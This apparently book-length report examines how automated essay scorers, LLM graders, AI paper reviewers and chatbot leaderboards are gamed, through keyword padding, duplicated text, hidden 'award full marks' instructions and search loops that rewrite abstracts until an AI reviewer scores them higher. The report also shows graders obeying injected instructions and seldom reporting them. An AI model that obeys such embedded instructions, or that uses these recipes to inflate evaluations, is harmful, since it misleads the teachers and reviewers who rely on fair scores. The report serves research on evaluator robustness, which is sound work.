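### Edgenuity's keyword rule

A much cruder scorer made the news in September 2020. Edgenuity, an online course platform, gave 12-year-old Lazare Simmons 50% for a short history answer within seconds of his submitting it. His mother, Dana Simmons, a historian, watched him complete more assignments, looked at the correct answers the platform displayed afterwards, and guessed that it was searching for keywords. He then started writing two sentences followed by a string of relevant words, and got full marks. Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is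 Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020), which quotes The Verge's original report, adds that students at other schools pasted the question into the answer box. One said this had earned full credit almost every time for a whole semester.

Both tricks make sense given the company's description of its scoring. The Independent's *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm* quotes the rule from Edgenuity's website. If an activity used keywords, an answer with none of them got 0% and an answer with at least one got 100%. On other questions, the percentage depended on the number of keywords. Under the first rule, copying a keyword from the question was often enough for full marks. An honest student who explained the point in other words could get nothing.

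The reports rest on a handful of students, but the published rule makes their accounts credible. More than 20,000 schools and 20 of the country's 25 largest districts used the platform. According to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, short answers made up only a small part of the work, which limits the effect on a final grade. Teachers could review and change the marks, though students told reporters that their teachers did not seem to do so.

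### A second copy of the essay

A trained transformer has no explicit rule like the one Edgenuity's students exploited, but it can learn something similar from marked essays. Ravindran and Choi ran their 2025 duplication test on a scorer they made by fine-tuning (further training) the language model DeBERTa to predict essay scores. The average rise of 0.93 is nearly a fifth of the range of the six-point scale. Essays that already had a 6 could not gain anything, so essays in the middle of the scale may well have gained more than the average.

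A student can paste a second copy of an essay into the same file in a few seconds, without knowing anything about the subject or the model. This probably works for much the same reason that BABEL worked on e-rater. Longer essays tend to have higher marks in the training data, and honest candidates hardly ever submit the same essay twice in one file, so the model has few examples that teach it to give no credit for the second copy.

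*Investigating Universal Attacks Against Transformers-Based AES Systems* found a similar weakness in the scoring of Portuguese essays. The researchers wrote essays using tricks that a student might discover after using a scorer for a while, such as repeating one sentence many times. On a scale from 0 to 1000, a scorer based on BERT gave one repetitive essay 800 points, and one based on Phi-3, a small LLM, gave it 560. Any competent examiner would put such an essay near the bottom. Using an LLM is therefore not a sufficient defence against repetition, at least if the model is small.

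### Padding and stock phrases on a newer scorer

Duplication lowered scores in the experiment by Walsh and Ivan, whose scorer uses models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They also tried less obvious padding, adding a sentence that named the skill the question assessed in one test and a summary of the scenario in another. The summary made answers 77% longer, but the average score rose only from 3.11 to 3.12.

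A plausible explanation is that this scorer gives credit only for signs of particular skills, and a summary of the question contains no new ones. But the two duplication experiments differ in much more than the scorer. Walsh and Ivan's answers averaged 54 words, so a second copy is easy to notice, and their test does not assess writing. Both researchers work for Acuity Insights, the company that administers the test. Their result is encouraging for one well-designed system, but they say it may not extend to others, particularly those with weaker models.

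Memorised material did a little better than padding. The stock sentence about being respectful raised the average score by 0.17 points and reduced the standard deviation from 1.17 to 1.02. This suggests that weak answers gained more than strong ones, so the average may understate the benefit to a student near a low pass mark. Walsh and Ivan tested only one such sentence, but a student could easily memorise five. Using an LLM to rewrite the answers in longer words raised their average reading level by nearly three school grades, but raised scores by only 0.11 points.

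They also matched answers with the wrong questions, which gives some idea of how a prepared answer would score. Answers averaged 3.11 with the right question, 2.38 with another question on the same skill, and 1.69 with a question on a different skill. Reciting a prepared answer would therefore lower a competent student's score but help someone with nothing to say, who would otherwise get the minimum score of 1.

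Evidence about length from other LLM graders is mixed. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, the model's scores correlated less with length than human scores did on the ASAP 2.0 essays, but somewhat more on the ELLIPSE essays. Students wrote these essays in good faith, and longer answers often contain better arguments, so the correlations don't show how adding empty sentences would affect a score.

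Tests of confident tone have a similar problem. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) used LLM graders that compare a written answer with a correct reference answer. The researchers had two other models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, answer difficult science questions with instructions to sound confident, write at length, or work several possible answers into one response. The graders judged these answers less correct. However, some of the instructions also told the two models that they did not need to be accurate, so part of the drop probably reflects worse answers rather than resistance to these tactics. A cleaner test would keep the content fixed and change only the tone, as a student would when polishing an answer.

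In the study, manipulative answers scored much higher when graders could give partial credit than when they had to choose between right and wrong. Some of this difference is due to partial credit itself, which can also give an honest wrong answer a few points. But essay rubrics nearly always give partial credit, so a bluff that earns nothing under right-or-wrong marking may still be worth trying in an essay.

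### Notes to the grader

When an LLM grades an essay, the student can also write to it directly. *This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Wharton School, describes the largest of these experiments on grading. AI models graded 72 papers by university students and 72 longer professional research papers on five criteria, including structure, use of evidence and depth of analysis. Each criterion was worth up to 2 points, for a total of 10. The rubric steered scores towards the middle of the scale to leave room for them to rise.

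The injections were instructions to award full marks whatever the quality of the paper. One was a single sentence, and the other was a long paragraph presented as overriding all earlier instructions. Wanjura and colleagues placed each one at the beginning, middle or end of the paper, making six versions, and graded the unaltered paper as a control. They repeated every combination ten times, which let them separate the effect of the injection from ordinary variation in scoring. They ran about 40,000 grading trials on three frontier model families, one of them in two configurations, and roughly 10,000 more on the older and smaller GPT-4o mini.

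| Model | Effect of the injections on scores |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero in almost every condition |
| GPT-5.2, with and without reasoning | Small, with no practical importance |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Over 10 percentage points for the long injection at the beginning or middle of the longer papers; none at the end |
| GPT-4o mini | Nearly 20 percentage points on average; largest for the long injection at the end |

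The average for the frontier models was about 2.6 percentage points, or a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale. A rise that small would rarely change a grade, but the average is a poor guide to any particular model. A university using Gemini 3 Pro would have had more reason to worry when grading dissertations than when grading short essays. The difference between GPT-4o mini and the others matters more, because small models are cheap and a school with thousands of essays to mark has a reason to choose one. A rise of 2 points out of 10 could easily turn a fail into a pass.

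The models almost never reported the injections. Frontier models mentioned them in 1.4% of trials, and GPT-4o mini never did. Frontier models mentioned the short version more often than the long one (2.3% and 0.6%), possibly because the long one also told them not to mention it. Nearly all the mentions concerned injections in the middle of a paper. A teacher who sees a normal-looking grade and comment can't conclude that the essay contained no injection. Wanjura and colleagues suggest having an LLM review the grading transcripts, but searching the essays themselves seems more direct.

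*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026) found a much larger effect than the frontier average. The researchers added a one-sentence instruction to the end of each essay from a national exam and repeated their nine-step evaluation. With no protection in the grading prompt, scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, or 24% of the maximum. The model, the prompt and the essays all differ from those in the Wharton experiment, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted such a note, but a school should not assume that its own grader will.

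Both experiments tested instructions to the grader, not shallow edits such as added length or a memorised phrase. A grader that ignores every instruction could still give extra marks for those edits.

### What testing bodies do about gaming

The most detailed public account of a testing company's defences is still ETS's, from 2018. Its e-rater software issues warnings, called advisories, for essays that repeat themselves too much, copy the question, stray from the topic, or are unusually long or short. In high-stakes exams, an essay that triggers one usually goes to a human rater. In exams such as the GRE, ETS also compares e-rater's score with a human's. If the two are far apart, expert raters mark the essay again, and ETS typically discards the e-rater score. A padded GRE essay therefore has to earn a high score from a person as well as from e-rater. Practice websites may have no human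 rater, and Cahill and colleagues suggest giving flagged nonsense a zero there.

A new advisory for detecting BABEL essays uses a classifier trained on e-rater's own features. It separated 21,851 nonsense essays from 19,409 honest ones without error. The more important test was on 434,656 essays from real exams, where false alarms could harm candidates. The advisory flagged 90 of these, about one in 5,000, and human raters had given all but one of the flagged essays the lowest mark or no mark at all. The paper's abstract reports 76 flags, but that figure covers only one of the five exam tasks. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2023) later patented the method under the paper's title.

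Perelman calls the advisory a solution to a problem that does not exist, since no student can use BABEL in an exam. He is right that it does not address the easier tricks. The classifier works so well because BABEL essays are unlike anything a student writes, and Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that essays with only some nonsense would be harder to identify. The classifier would probably not flag an honest essay with two empty paragraphs and a few memorised words.

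Memorised text is the more realistic concern for testing bodies. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China more than half a point higher on average than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be part of the reason, because a long memorised passage is grammatical and well organised even when it hardly addresses the question. Perelman suggests another possible cause: e-rater misses many of the errors that Mandarin speakers tend to make with "a" and "the". The two explanations call for different remedies, and only the first involves manipulation.

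*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) addresses memorisation with software that looks for essay templates, which are stock sentences with gaps for the topic. The paper separates gaming from writing off topic, because a candidate who writes off topic may simply have misread the question. Intent can also be unclear with templates, though less so. Teachers encourage learners to use phrases such as "on the other hand", and there is no obvious point at which a set of useful phrases becomes a memorised essay.

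Pearson's Intelligent Essay Assessor looks for essays that are statistical outliers, and its operators can make the check stricter for important exams. Engines still need testing despite such checks, because those that look similar can respond very differently to the same manipulation. Higgins and Heilman, in a study cited by Cahill and colleagues, tried extra length, words from the question and general academic vocabulary on three short-answer scorers. Susceptibility varied greatly, and the researchers concluded that nobody could estimate it from an engine's design alone. Laarmann-Quante and colleagues, in an experiment described in *GradingAttack*, found that weaknesses also varied with the language and the question.

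Universities are now considering AI help with marking, and they will face these problems with less experience than the testing companies have. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which LLMs marked more generously than humans. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that models mostly marked lower. Unless a university compares its AI grader with its own markers, it will not know how many students are close enough to a grade boundary for a small shift in marks to change their grade.

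### The threat model for essay grading

The table separates pupils doing homework from candidates in supervised exams because they can make very different edits. The third column covers instructions to an LLM grader. The effort entries are estimates.

| Entry | Padding or keywords in homework | Memorised text in an exam | Note to an LLM grader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Full marks, or a pass without knowing the answer | A higher score or a required minimum | The maximum mark |
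| Knowledge | That software does the marking; a few scores may reveal the rule | Which phrases and features earn credit, often from a coach | That an LLM reads the essay |
| Access | The answer box or uploaded file | The answer box, under supervision | The essay; an uploaded file also allows hidden text |
| Skill | Copying and pasting | A good memory and enough English to fit the text to the question | Writing or finding a short instruction |
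| Effort | Seconds for each answer | Hours of preparation, reusable across questions | A few minutes once, then seconds |
| Feedback | Often an immediate score, with new attempts every week | Scores from practice websites; usually one result from the exam itself | A mark for each assignment; trials at home on a similar model |
| Penalty | A lower mark if the edit backfires, or trouble if a teacher reads it | A low mark from a human rater who recognises the text | A possible misconduct case if a person finds it |

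Unlike job applicants, pupils get feedback on each piece of work, and the Simmons family needed only a few assignments to work out how to get full marks. When a platform returns instant scores, displays the expected answers and leaves the review to busy teachers, pupils can find a shallow edit that raises their scores by trial and error. Delaying the score would slow this down, but pupils would also lose the quick feedback that is one of the better reasons for using such software.

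## AI review of research papers: new wording, same science

A researcher who submits a paper to a conference waits weeks or months for one set of reviews, so trial and error on the real system is slow. But language models now write many of those reviews, and researchers can run a similar model themselves as often as they like.

Some conferences officially use LLMs as reviewers. In 2026 the AI conference AAAI supplied reviews written entirely by an LLM alongside the human ones. At Agents4Science, an experimental conference that accepts papers written by AI, three LLMs reviewed each submission and human experts then looked at the papers that scored above 4, according to Li and colleagues. Reviewers also use LLMs informally. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection software classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews (21%)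 at ICLR 2026, another AI conference, as fully AI-generated. That is about four such reviews for every five papers.

ICLR 2026 allowed reviewers to use LLMs if they disclosed it, CVPR 2026 banned LLM-written reviews, and ICML 2026 let authors choose between a ban and limited use. ICML tried to enforce its ban by watermarking the PDFs it sent to reviewers. It flagged about 1% of reviews and rejected 497 papers as a result. These rejections were penalties for reviewers' use of LLMs, not for tricks in the papers.

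### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that researchers were hiding instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before publication. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) examines 18 such manuscripts and sorts the instructions into four types, ranging from a simple demand for a positive review to a detailed framework for evaluating the paper.

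The article rejects the defence that hidden text is a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules, because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. A trap would work just as well if it asked for an odd phrase and didn't try to influence the verdict. Eighteen manuscripts are weak evidence of how common the practice is, since authors can hide text during review and delete it before publication.

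Conferences responded by banning hidden instructions. ICLR 2026 treats them as collusion and can hold both authors and reviewers responsible. Under ICML 2026's call for papers, they can lead to rejection without review. ICML also allows authors to use LLMs to help them write, so an author can still ask a chatbot to reword the abstract without breaking any rule.

Hidden instructions still work on some reviewing software. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) inserted one after the conclusion of each of 50 rejected papers and ran four review systems on them. One system's average score rose from 6.68 to 8.00. The average for the researchers' own system rose only from 6.44 to 6.70, but the changes for individual papers varied widely (a standard deviation of 1.85). Their system, which reads each page as an image as well as text, detected the hidden text in eight papers and usually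 treated it as a serious ethical violation. In the Wharton grading experiment, by contrast, most of the frontier models hardly responded to injected instructions, so the risk depends heavily on the model and the software around it.

### Searching for a better abstract

The reworded abstracts that Li and colleagues tested came from a search. For each paper, a program worked as follows:

1. A language model writes four new versions of the abstract.
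2. An AI reviewer reviews the whole paper six times with each version, and the program averages the six overall ratings.
3. If the best version beats the current abstract, it replaces it. Scores for soundness, presentation and contribution break ties.
4. The program repeats the process from the new abstract, for five rounds in total.

That makes 20 candidate abstracts and 120 reviews, all for about a dollar. Li and colleagues ran the search with three sets of rewriting instructions:

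- *Meaning-preserving* rewording keeps every claim and changes only the words. The model also checks each version against the original and discards any that differ in meaning.
- *Rewriting* produces a new abstract from a summary of the full paper. It can change the emphasis but has to stay faithful to the summary.
- *Overclaiming* cuts cautious wording and stresses novelty and importance. The instructions are milder than the name suggests, since they forbid invented results and ask for claims the author could defend.

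The main test used 80 rejected papers, half from ICLR 2025 and half AI-written ones from Agents4Science. With the best of the three strategies, more than 60% of papers got a higher average rating after the edit. This is weak evidence, because reviewing an unchanged paper again would raise its average nearly half the time. The rise was statistically significant for about 38% of papers. Luck would produce a significant rise in at most about 5% of papers for one strategy, or 15% for three, so most of these rises are probably real. Trying all three strategies would cost roughly three times as much as a single search.

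Li and colleagues report average gains of 1.31 points on the ten-point scale with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini, but these averages cover only the papers on which the attack succeeded. If the other papers' scores did not change, the average gains over all 80 papers would be about 0.5 and 0.3 points. The gains for successful papers are also likely to be somewhat too high, because a paper that got high scores by chance after the edit was more likely to count as a success.

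Rewriting was the most effective strategy for inflating scores, especially against GPT 5.4 Mini. Rewriting and meaning-preserving rewording inflated the scores of human-written papers more easily than those of AI-written ones. Among clearly rejected papers, overclaiming succeeded more often on those written by AI.

### From higher ratings to different decisions

Low initial ratings were the easiest to raise. Among papers that the AI reviewer first rated below 4, the best-of-three attack succeeded more than half the time, with an average gain of at least 1.25 points. Among those first rated between 4 and 7, it succeeded less than 30% of the time, with a gain of about 0.75 points.

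Rewording could flip more decisions on borderline papers than on clear rejections, even though it raises borderline scores less. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it, so a paper that rises from 5.25 to 6 may get in, while one that rises from 3 to 4.25 is still well below the threshold. However, Li and colleagues worry that rewording can reverse clear rejections, and some individual reviews did jump from 3 to 6.

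The effect on a decision also depends on the share of reviews written by AI. If AI writes one review in five, as at ICLR 2026, a one-point rise in AI ratings adds only about 0.2 points to a typical paper's average. At a conference like Agents4Science, where AI scores decide which papers human experts see, the full point counts. An area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, might also give an AI review extra weight if it sounds confident. Repeated AI reviews of the same paper agreed more closely after rewriting and meaning-preserving rewording, so an area chair who ran the AI reviewer several times would find the inflated rating more convincing.

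The attack worked less well on 20 papers published in *Nature Communications*. With the rewriting strategy alone, it passed the strict test on four papers with Gemini 3 Flash and on one with GPT 5.4 Mini, which is no more than chance could produce. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the abstract makes up only about 1.5% of these longer papers, compared with 3.5% of the conference papers. Another possible reason is that these papers were better to begin with. In the main test, the scores of highly rated papers were also harder to inflate.

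### Attacking a reviewer the author cannot identify

An author seldom knows which model will review the paper. Li and colleagues therefore took abstracts optimised on the two small models and tested them with different review prompts and on other models, including the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The attack succeeded less often, but the gains on successful papers were about as large as before. An author can therefore optimise an abstract on one model and still have some chance of success with another.

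Li and colleagues extended the search from 5 rounds to 50, at about 17 times the usual cost, for one paper on which the ordinary search had failed to find a significant improvement. The rating rose by about one point more than the half-point gained in the ordinary search. This is a single example, but it suggests that spending more could raise the success rate above 38%.

In an earlier experiment, searching for high-scoring wording raised scores more than paraphrasing alone. Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had a language model paraphrase the abstracts of rejected papers. Plain paraphrases raised the average score under ICLR's instructions from 4.2 to 4.6. The search raised it to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on the model that wrote the paraphrases, by showing that model its previous paraphrases and their scores so that it could adjust the wording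 to score higher. The search ran for 32 rounds, with eight new abstracts per round and eight reviews of each abstract, or more than 2,000 reviews per paper. Kaneko also found that paraphrasing submissions before review can partly undo the effect.

### Editing everything except the evidence

In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) edited papers with a program that could rewrite the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, and rephrase the descriptions of methods and results. It could not change data, tables, figures, equations, proofs or numerical results.

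The program starts with three AI reviews of the original paper and runs for up to eight rounds. In each round, it lists the recurring strengths and complaints, chooses from more than 20 types of edit, makes the changes and gets three new reviews. Another LLM then compares the new reviews with the original ones. The program keeps the new version only if the praise has clearly grown, the criticism has not become much harsher, and the overall result is better than that of the best version so far.

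Yang and colleagues tested this on more than 500 recent preprints not yet published in a journal or conference. They left out papers with very low or very high AI ratings. They counted an attack as successful if the average rating rose by at least one point on a ten-point scale.

| AI reviewer | Average before | Average after | Average gain | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.80 | 5.27 | 1.47 | 87.0% |
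| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.18 | 5.42 | 1.24 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.12 | 6.03 | 0.91 | 58.4% |

Yang and colleagues' average success rate across the three models was 75.1%, and the average gain was 1.21 points. The gains are averaged over failed attempts too, so they are much larger than Li and colleagues' despite the similar headline figures. The success rates are harder to compare because one study required a fixed rise and the other a statistically significant one. Noise is unlikely to explain Yang and colleagues' result, since repeated ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of only 0.10 to 0.28 points.

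Attacks on GPT-5-mini had the lowest success rate, but it was also the only model whose average score rose from below the acceptance threshold to above it. Its decisions may therefore have flipped most often.

### Why reframing beat polishing

Yang and colleagues counted how often rounds with each type of edit produced a new best version. The average for all rounds was 30.8%. The rate was 49.3% for rounds that rewrote the related-work section to set the paper apart from earlier research and 44.9% for those that expanded the discussion of existing results. It was 27.8% for local polishing and 26.5% for presenting a method as a formal algorithm box.

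This is probably because an AI reviewer relies on the paper's own account of its importance. Judging whether a result is new requires knowing the earlier research, which takes more work than repeating the introduction. Yang and colleagues describe a paper that tested a new measure on two datasets. The first AI review gave it a 3 and criticized two datasets as too few for a leading conference. The program then described the same datasets as complementary. The next review praised them as complementary and raised the rating to 6, although it still called the experiments narrow. When the revised paper claimed to be the first to address a problem, the review repeated that claim too, whereas polishing a sentence adds no such claim for the reviewer to repeat.

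The comparison is only suggestive, because the program chose its edits in response to the reviews and often made several in one round. The types of edit also overlap. Yang and colleagues class removing self-deprecating words, such as "preliminary", as surface editing, yet its rate was 40.0%, higher than the 37.4% for reframing the abstract. This makes sense if reviewers repeat what a paper says about itself, because "preliminary" is also a judgement of the paper's merit.

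### Why answering criticism often backfired

Rewording the paper increased praise more often than it softened criticism. The reviews described the paper's strengths more favourably in 86.1% of rounds. Their criticism became milder in 68.4% of rounds and harsher in the other 31.6%.

The program could always make a strength more prominent, but it could not supply a missing experiment. In the paper with two datasets, it added a reason for leaving out one comparison. The new review mentioned the reason and was milder in its criticism, but still pointed out that the comparison was missing. Such an edit could also backfire by drawing attention to the gap.

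The program fixed none of the six weaknesses in that paper's original review, but the new review omitted three of them and described the other three more mildly. It also listed two new weaknesses, both minor limitations that the program had added to the discussion. Admitting these limitations seems to have shifted the reviewer's criticism towards them and away from larger faults.

In 15.8% of the rounds that raised the score, the criticism got worse. But when a paper had a concrete gap, such as testing on only one dataset, its rating tended to level off between 5.0 and 5.5, below the acceptance threshold.

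These figures rely on an LLM's comparison of the reviews. In a test on pairs of human reviews with clearly different ratings, the LLM correctly identified which review gave the higher rating in 85% to 97% of cases. The comparisons used Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three reviewers, so the check was not fully independent for that model's reviews.

### One rewrite, without a search

Most authors would not build a program like this, but many could paste a paper into a chatbot. Baumann and colleagues tested a similar method, which they call paper laundering. They gave an LLM each paper's full source file and one AI review, and asked it to rewrite the paper in a single step. AI review scores for 60 ICLR 2026 papers rose by an average of 0.45 points. The similarity between pairs of papers also rose by 6.5%.

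Yang and colleagues repeated the single rewrite on a subset of their own papers and compared it with three iterative methods. Each cell gives the average gain and the share of papers that gained at least a point.

| Method | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 (30.0%) | 0.25 (28.3%) |
| Short search over abstracts, based on Kaneko's method | 0.46 (36.7%) | 0.27 (30.0%) |
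| Eight rounds of revision with a fixed set of edits | 0.90 (53.3%) | 0.55 (41.7%) |
| Yang and colleagues' full method | 1.53 (86.7%) | 1.02 (73.3%) |

The single rewrite achieved about a quarter of the full method's gain, but it raised the scores of nearly three in ten papers by at least a point. Repeated revision with a fixed set of edits achieved more than half of the full method's gain. The program for those revisions was not explicitly aimed at exploiting the reviewer, so an honest author who kept revising in response to AI feedback might get some of the same benefit without trying to manipulate the reviewer. The abstract search did poorly partly because it ran for only 8 rounds with 3 candidates each, far fewer than in Kaneko's own experiment.

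Baumann and colleagues set no limits on what the LLM could change, so the rewrite may have altered some papers' claims as well as their style. Their experiment is therefore a realistic test of what an author might do, but weaker evidence that wording alone raises scores.

### Do clearer papers deserve higher scores?

Peer review is supposed to reward clear writing, so the edited papers may deserve part of their gains. Yang and colleagues accept this, but argue that clarity cannot explain why a reviewer would start to praise the same two datasets it had criticised. Li and colleagues found that soundness scores rose more than presentation scores, which also suggests that clearer writing does not fully explain the gains.

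Kaneko's experiment provides better evidence because it included plain paraphrases for comparison. Three PhD students rated 64 abstracts on whether they kept the original meaning and read naturally. Abstracts optimised by the search did about as well as plain paraphrases on both questions, yet the AI reviewers scored papers with the optimised abstracts much higher. An abstract can read naturally without being clear, but a large improvement in clarity would probably have shown up in these ratings.

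The transfer results also help to separate clarity from exploitation. Clearer writing should raise a paper's scores from most competent reviewers, whichever model guided the edits. In Yang and colleagues' transfer test, scores rose by an average of 1.42 points from the model used in the search and 0.88 points from other models. The smallest gain was 0.13 points, for papers optimised on GPT-5-mini and scored by Sonnet 4.5. The part of the gain that didn't transfer probably came from adapting to one model's preferences, while the rest could come from clarity or from preferences that the models share.

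Spelling mistakes would be an even clearer test, because nobody thinks they improve a paper. *Breaking the Reviewer* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searched for small changes to spelling, punctuation, word choice and style that would raise scores from four older models, including GPT-4o. Between 71% and 92% of attempts succeeded. But success meant a rise of one point in the sum of eight scores, an average of an eighth of a point each. The search also made 25 to 69 queries per paper and kept the best result, so some successes may be due to chance.

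The strongest evidence that the edits changed the science comes from Yang and colleagues' own check. Three people compared 30 pairs of papers without knowing which version was the original, and judged that 20 pairs had the same scientific content. On a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 meant no difference, the experimental setup scored 1.93, but the conclusions and main claims scored 0.97. Yang and colleagues take this as support for their view that the science stayed the same. But a paper's conclusions are part of its science, so it would be more accurate to say that the edits kept the evidence and changed the claims.

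The higher ratings may still have been unfair. Bolder conclusions from the same data don't make a paper better, and a careful human reviewer might mark it down for overclaiming. But neither Yang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues asked human reviewers to score both versions of a paper, so the change in V, the score competent people would give, is unknown. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same general point in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and institutional records. A change in score with the science held fixed shows that the reviewer is sensitive to presentation. It does not by itself show whether the cause was manipulation or clearer writing, or that a conference's decisions would change. A convincing test would give each version to a separate group of human reviewers who did not know about the experiment.

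### Which AI reviewers the tests cover

The main results come from models that differ in age, size and developer:

| Study | AI reviewers |
| --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash directly; GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in transfer tests |
| Yang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini |
| Baumann and colleagues | Reviewing agents based on GPT-5.1 and Claude |
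| Kaneko | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 |

Li and colleagues tested the newest large models in the table, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only on abstracts optimised for other models. They also ran every model with a low reasoning budget, so the results may not apply to a reviewer that reasons at length. Developers have released stronger models since, and a conference would need to test the one it plans to use. The gains were smaller for Sonnet 4.5 than for Sonnet 4, but one pair of models is not enough to establish a trend.

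The studies also disagree about how well AI reviewers match human ones before anyone manipulates a paper. Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores on their 60 papers, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. Yang and colleagues found correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 with human scores on 64 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025. Those papers were already public, so the models may have seen them, and perhaps their reviews, during training. Yang and colleagues avoided published papers in their main experiment for that reason. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, many papers get the wrong AI score even when nobody manipulates them.

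### The threat model for paper review

The table separates a single rewrite from a search because they require different amounts of skill and feedback. The effort entries for hidden instructions and the single rewrite are estimates.

| Entry | Hidden instruction | One rewrite by a chatbot | Search with an AI reviewer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A favourable AI review | A higher AI rating | A rating above the acceptance threshold |
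| Knowledge | That an LLM may read the paper | The same | The venue's review criteria; the exact model helps but is not essential |
| Access | The manuscript file | The manuscript file | The manuscript file and any similar model |
| Skill | Basic word processing | Ability to use a chatbot | Ability to write or run a short program |
| Effort | A few minutes | Minutes, plus time to check the new text | About five minutes and $1 for an abstract; more for a whole paper |
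| Feedback | One set of reviews after a long wait; trials at home | One AI review before the rewrite | Dozens or hundreds of AI reviews at home |
| Penalty | Rejection without review, and possibly sanctions on other submissions | None where the rules allow AI writing help | The same, though a human reviewer may object to exaggerated claims |

A conference could ban rewriting intended to raise AI scores, but it would have to prove the author's intent. A paragraph that explains what is new about a result may be helpful or misleading, and a reviewer can only tell which by checking it against the evidence and earlier research.

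Conferences can also make the search easier without meaning to. ICML 2026 offered authors AI feedback on their papers before the submission deadline, through a Google tool. This helps honest authors, particularly those without experienced colleagues to ask. But if a conference used the same model to score submissions, authors could test their wording directly on that model instead of relying on transfer from another one.

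## Chatbot leaderboards: style and constant answers

Researchers seldom know which model will review their papers, but a chatbot developer can often run a leaderboard's official judge before submitting anything. A chatbot leaderboard publicly ranks language models by how well they answer questions. On Chatbot Arena, one of the best known, people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) says that collecting enough votes for a new model can take weeks or even months. Automatic leaderboards avoid this wait by using an LLM judge.

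The developer gains most from a high leaderboard rank, because it is good publicity for a new model. The model writes the answers, so the developer usually influences them indirectly, for example by telling the model to write longer answers.

### How comparisons become a win rate

AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic leaderboard, has a fixed set of 805 questions and tasks. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, describe how it scores a model:

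1. The new model and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all 805 questions.
2. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads each question with both answers, in random order. It returns the probability that the new model's answer is better.
3. The leaderboard averages these probabilities and multiplies by 100. The result is the win rate.

If the judge gave the new model a probability of 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half, the win rate would be 60%. The baseline scores 50% against itself.

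When job applicants are compared with each other, an edit loses its value once everyone makes it. AlpacaEval lacks this protection because it compares every model with the same fixed baseline answers. An edit that helps a model beat those answers raises its win rate however many other developers use it, though their use of it can cancel the gain in rank.

### Longer answers and the correction for length

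AlpacaEval's designers controlled for the order of the answers but not for their length, because the human raters in their data also preferred longer answers. This became a mistake once developers were competing for places on the leaderboard. Dubois and colleagues asked several models to answer in as much detail as possible and compared the win rates of these answers with those of the models' normal answers, first without and then with a correction for length.

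| Model | Normal | Detailed | Normal, corrected | Detailed, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0% | 64.3% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8% | 23.2% | 30.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

Before the correction, adding one sentence to the prompt asking for detailed answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 14 points. Asking for concise answers instead lowered it to 22.9%.

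The correction is a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

p = logistic(θ + φ · tanh(ΔL/σ) + ψγ)

Here p is the probability that the new model wins, and θ is its general advantage over the baseline. ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the result. Because tanh flattens out, very long answers gain little over long ones. The last term accounts for the difficulty of the question. To get the corrected win rate, the leaderboard sets ΔL to zero and averages p over all questions.

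Suppose θ is −0.4, the length term is +0.8, and the question has no effect. The model then has a 60% chance of winning, compared with 40% without the length term.

The correction removed nearly all of the gain for GPT-4 Turbo but less than half of the gain for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can contain more useful information. The corrected ranking also correlated slightly better with Chatbot Arena's (0.98 instead of 0.94), though that improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

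Several open models fell in the ranking and many commercial models rose. One version of GPT-4 climbed 20 places, while a fine-tuned Mistral model that wrote answers more than twice as long dropped eight. Dubois and colleagues think open models had been exploiting the length bias. This may not have been deliberate, because a model trained to score well with a similar judge would learn to write long answers.

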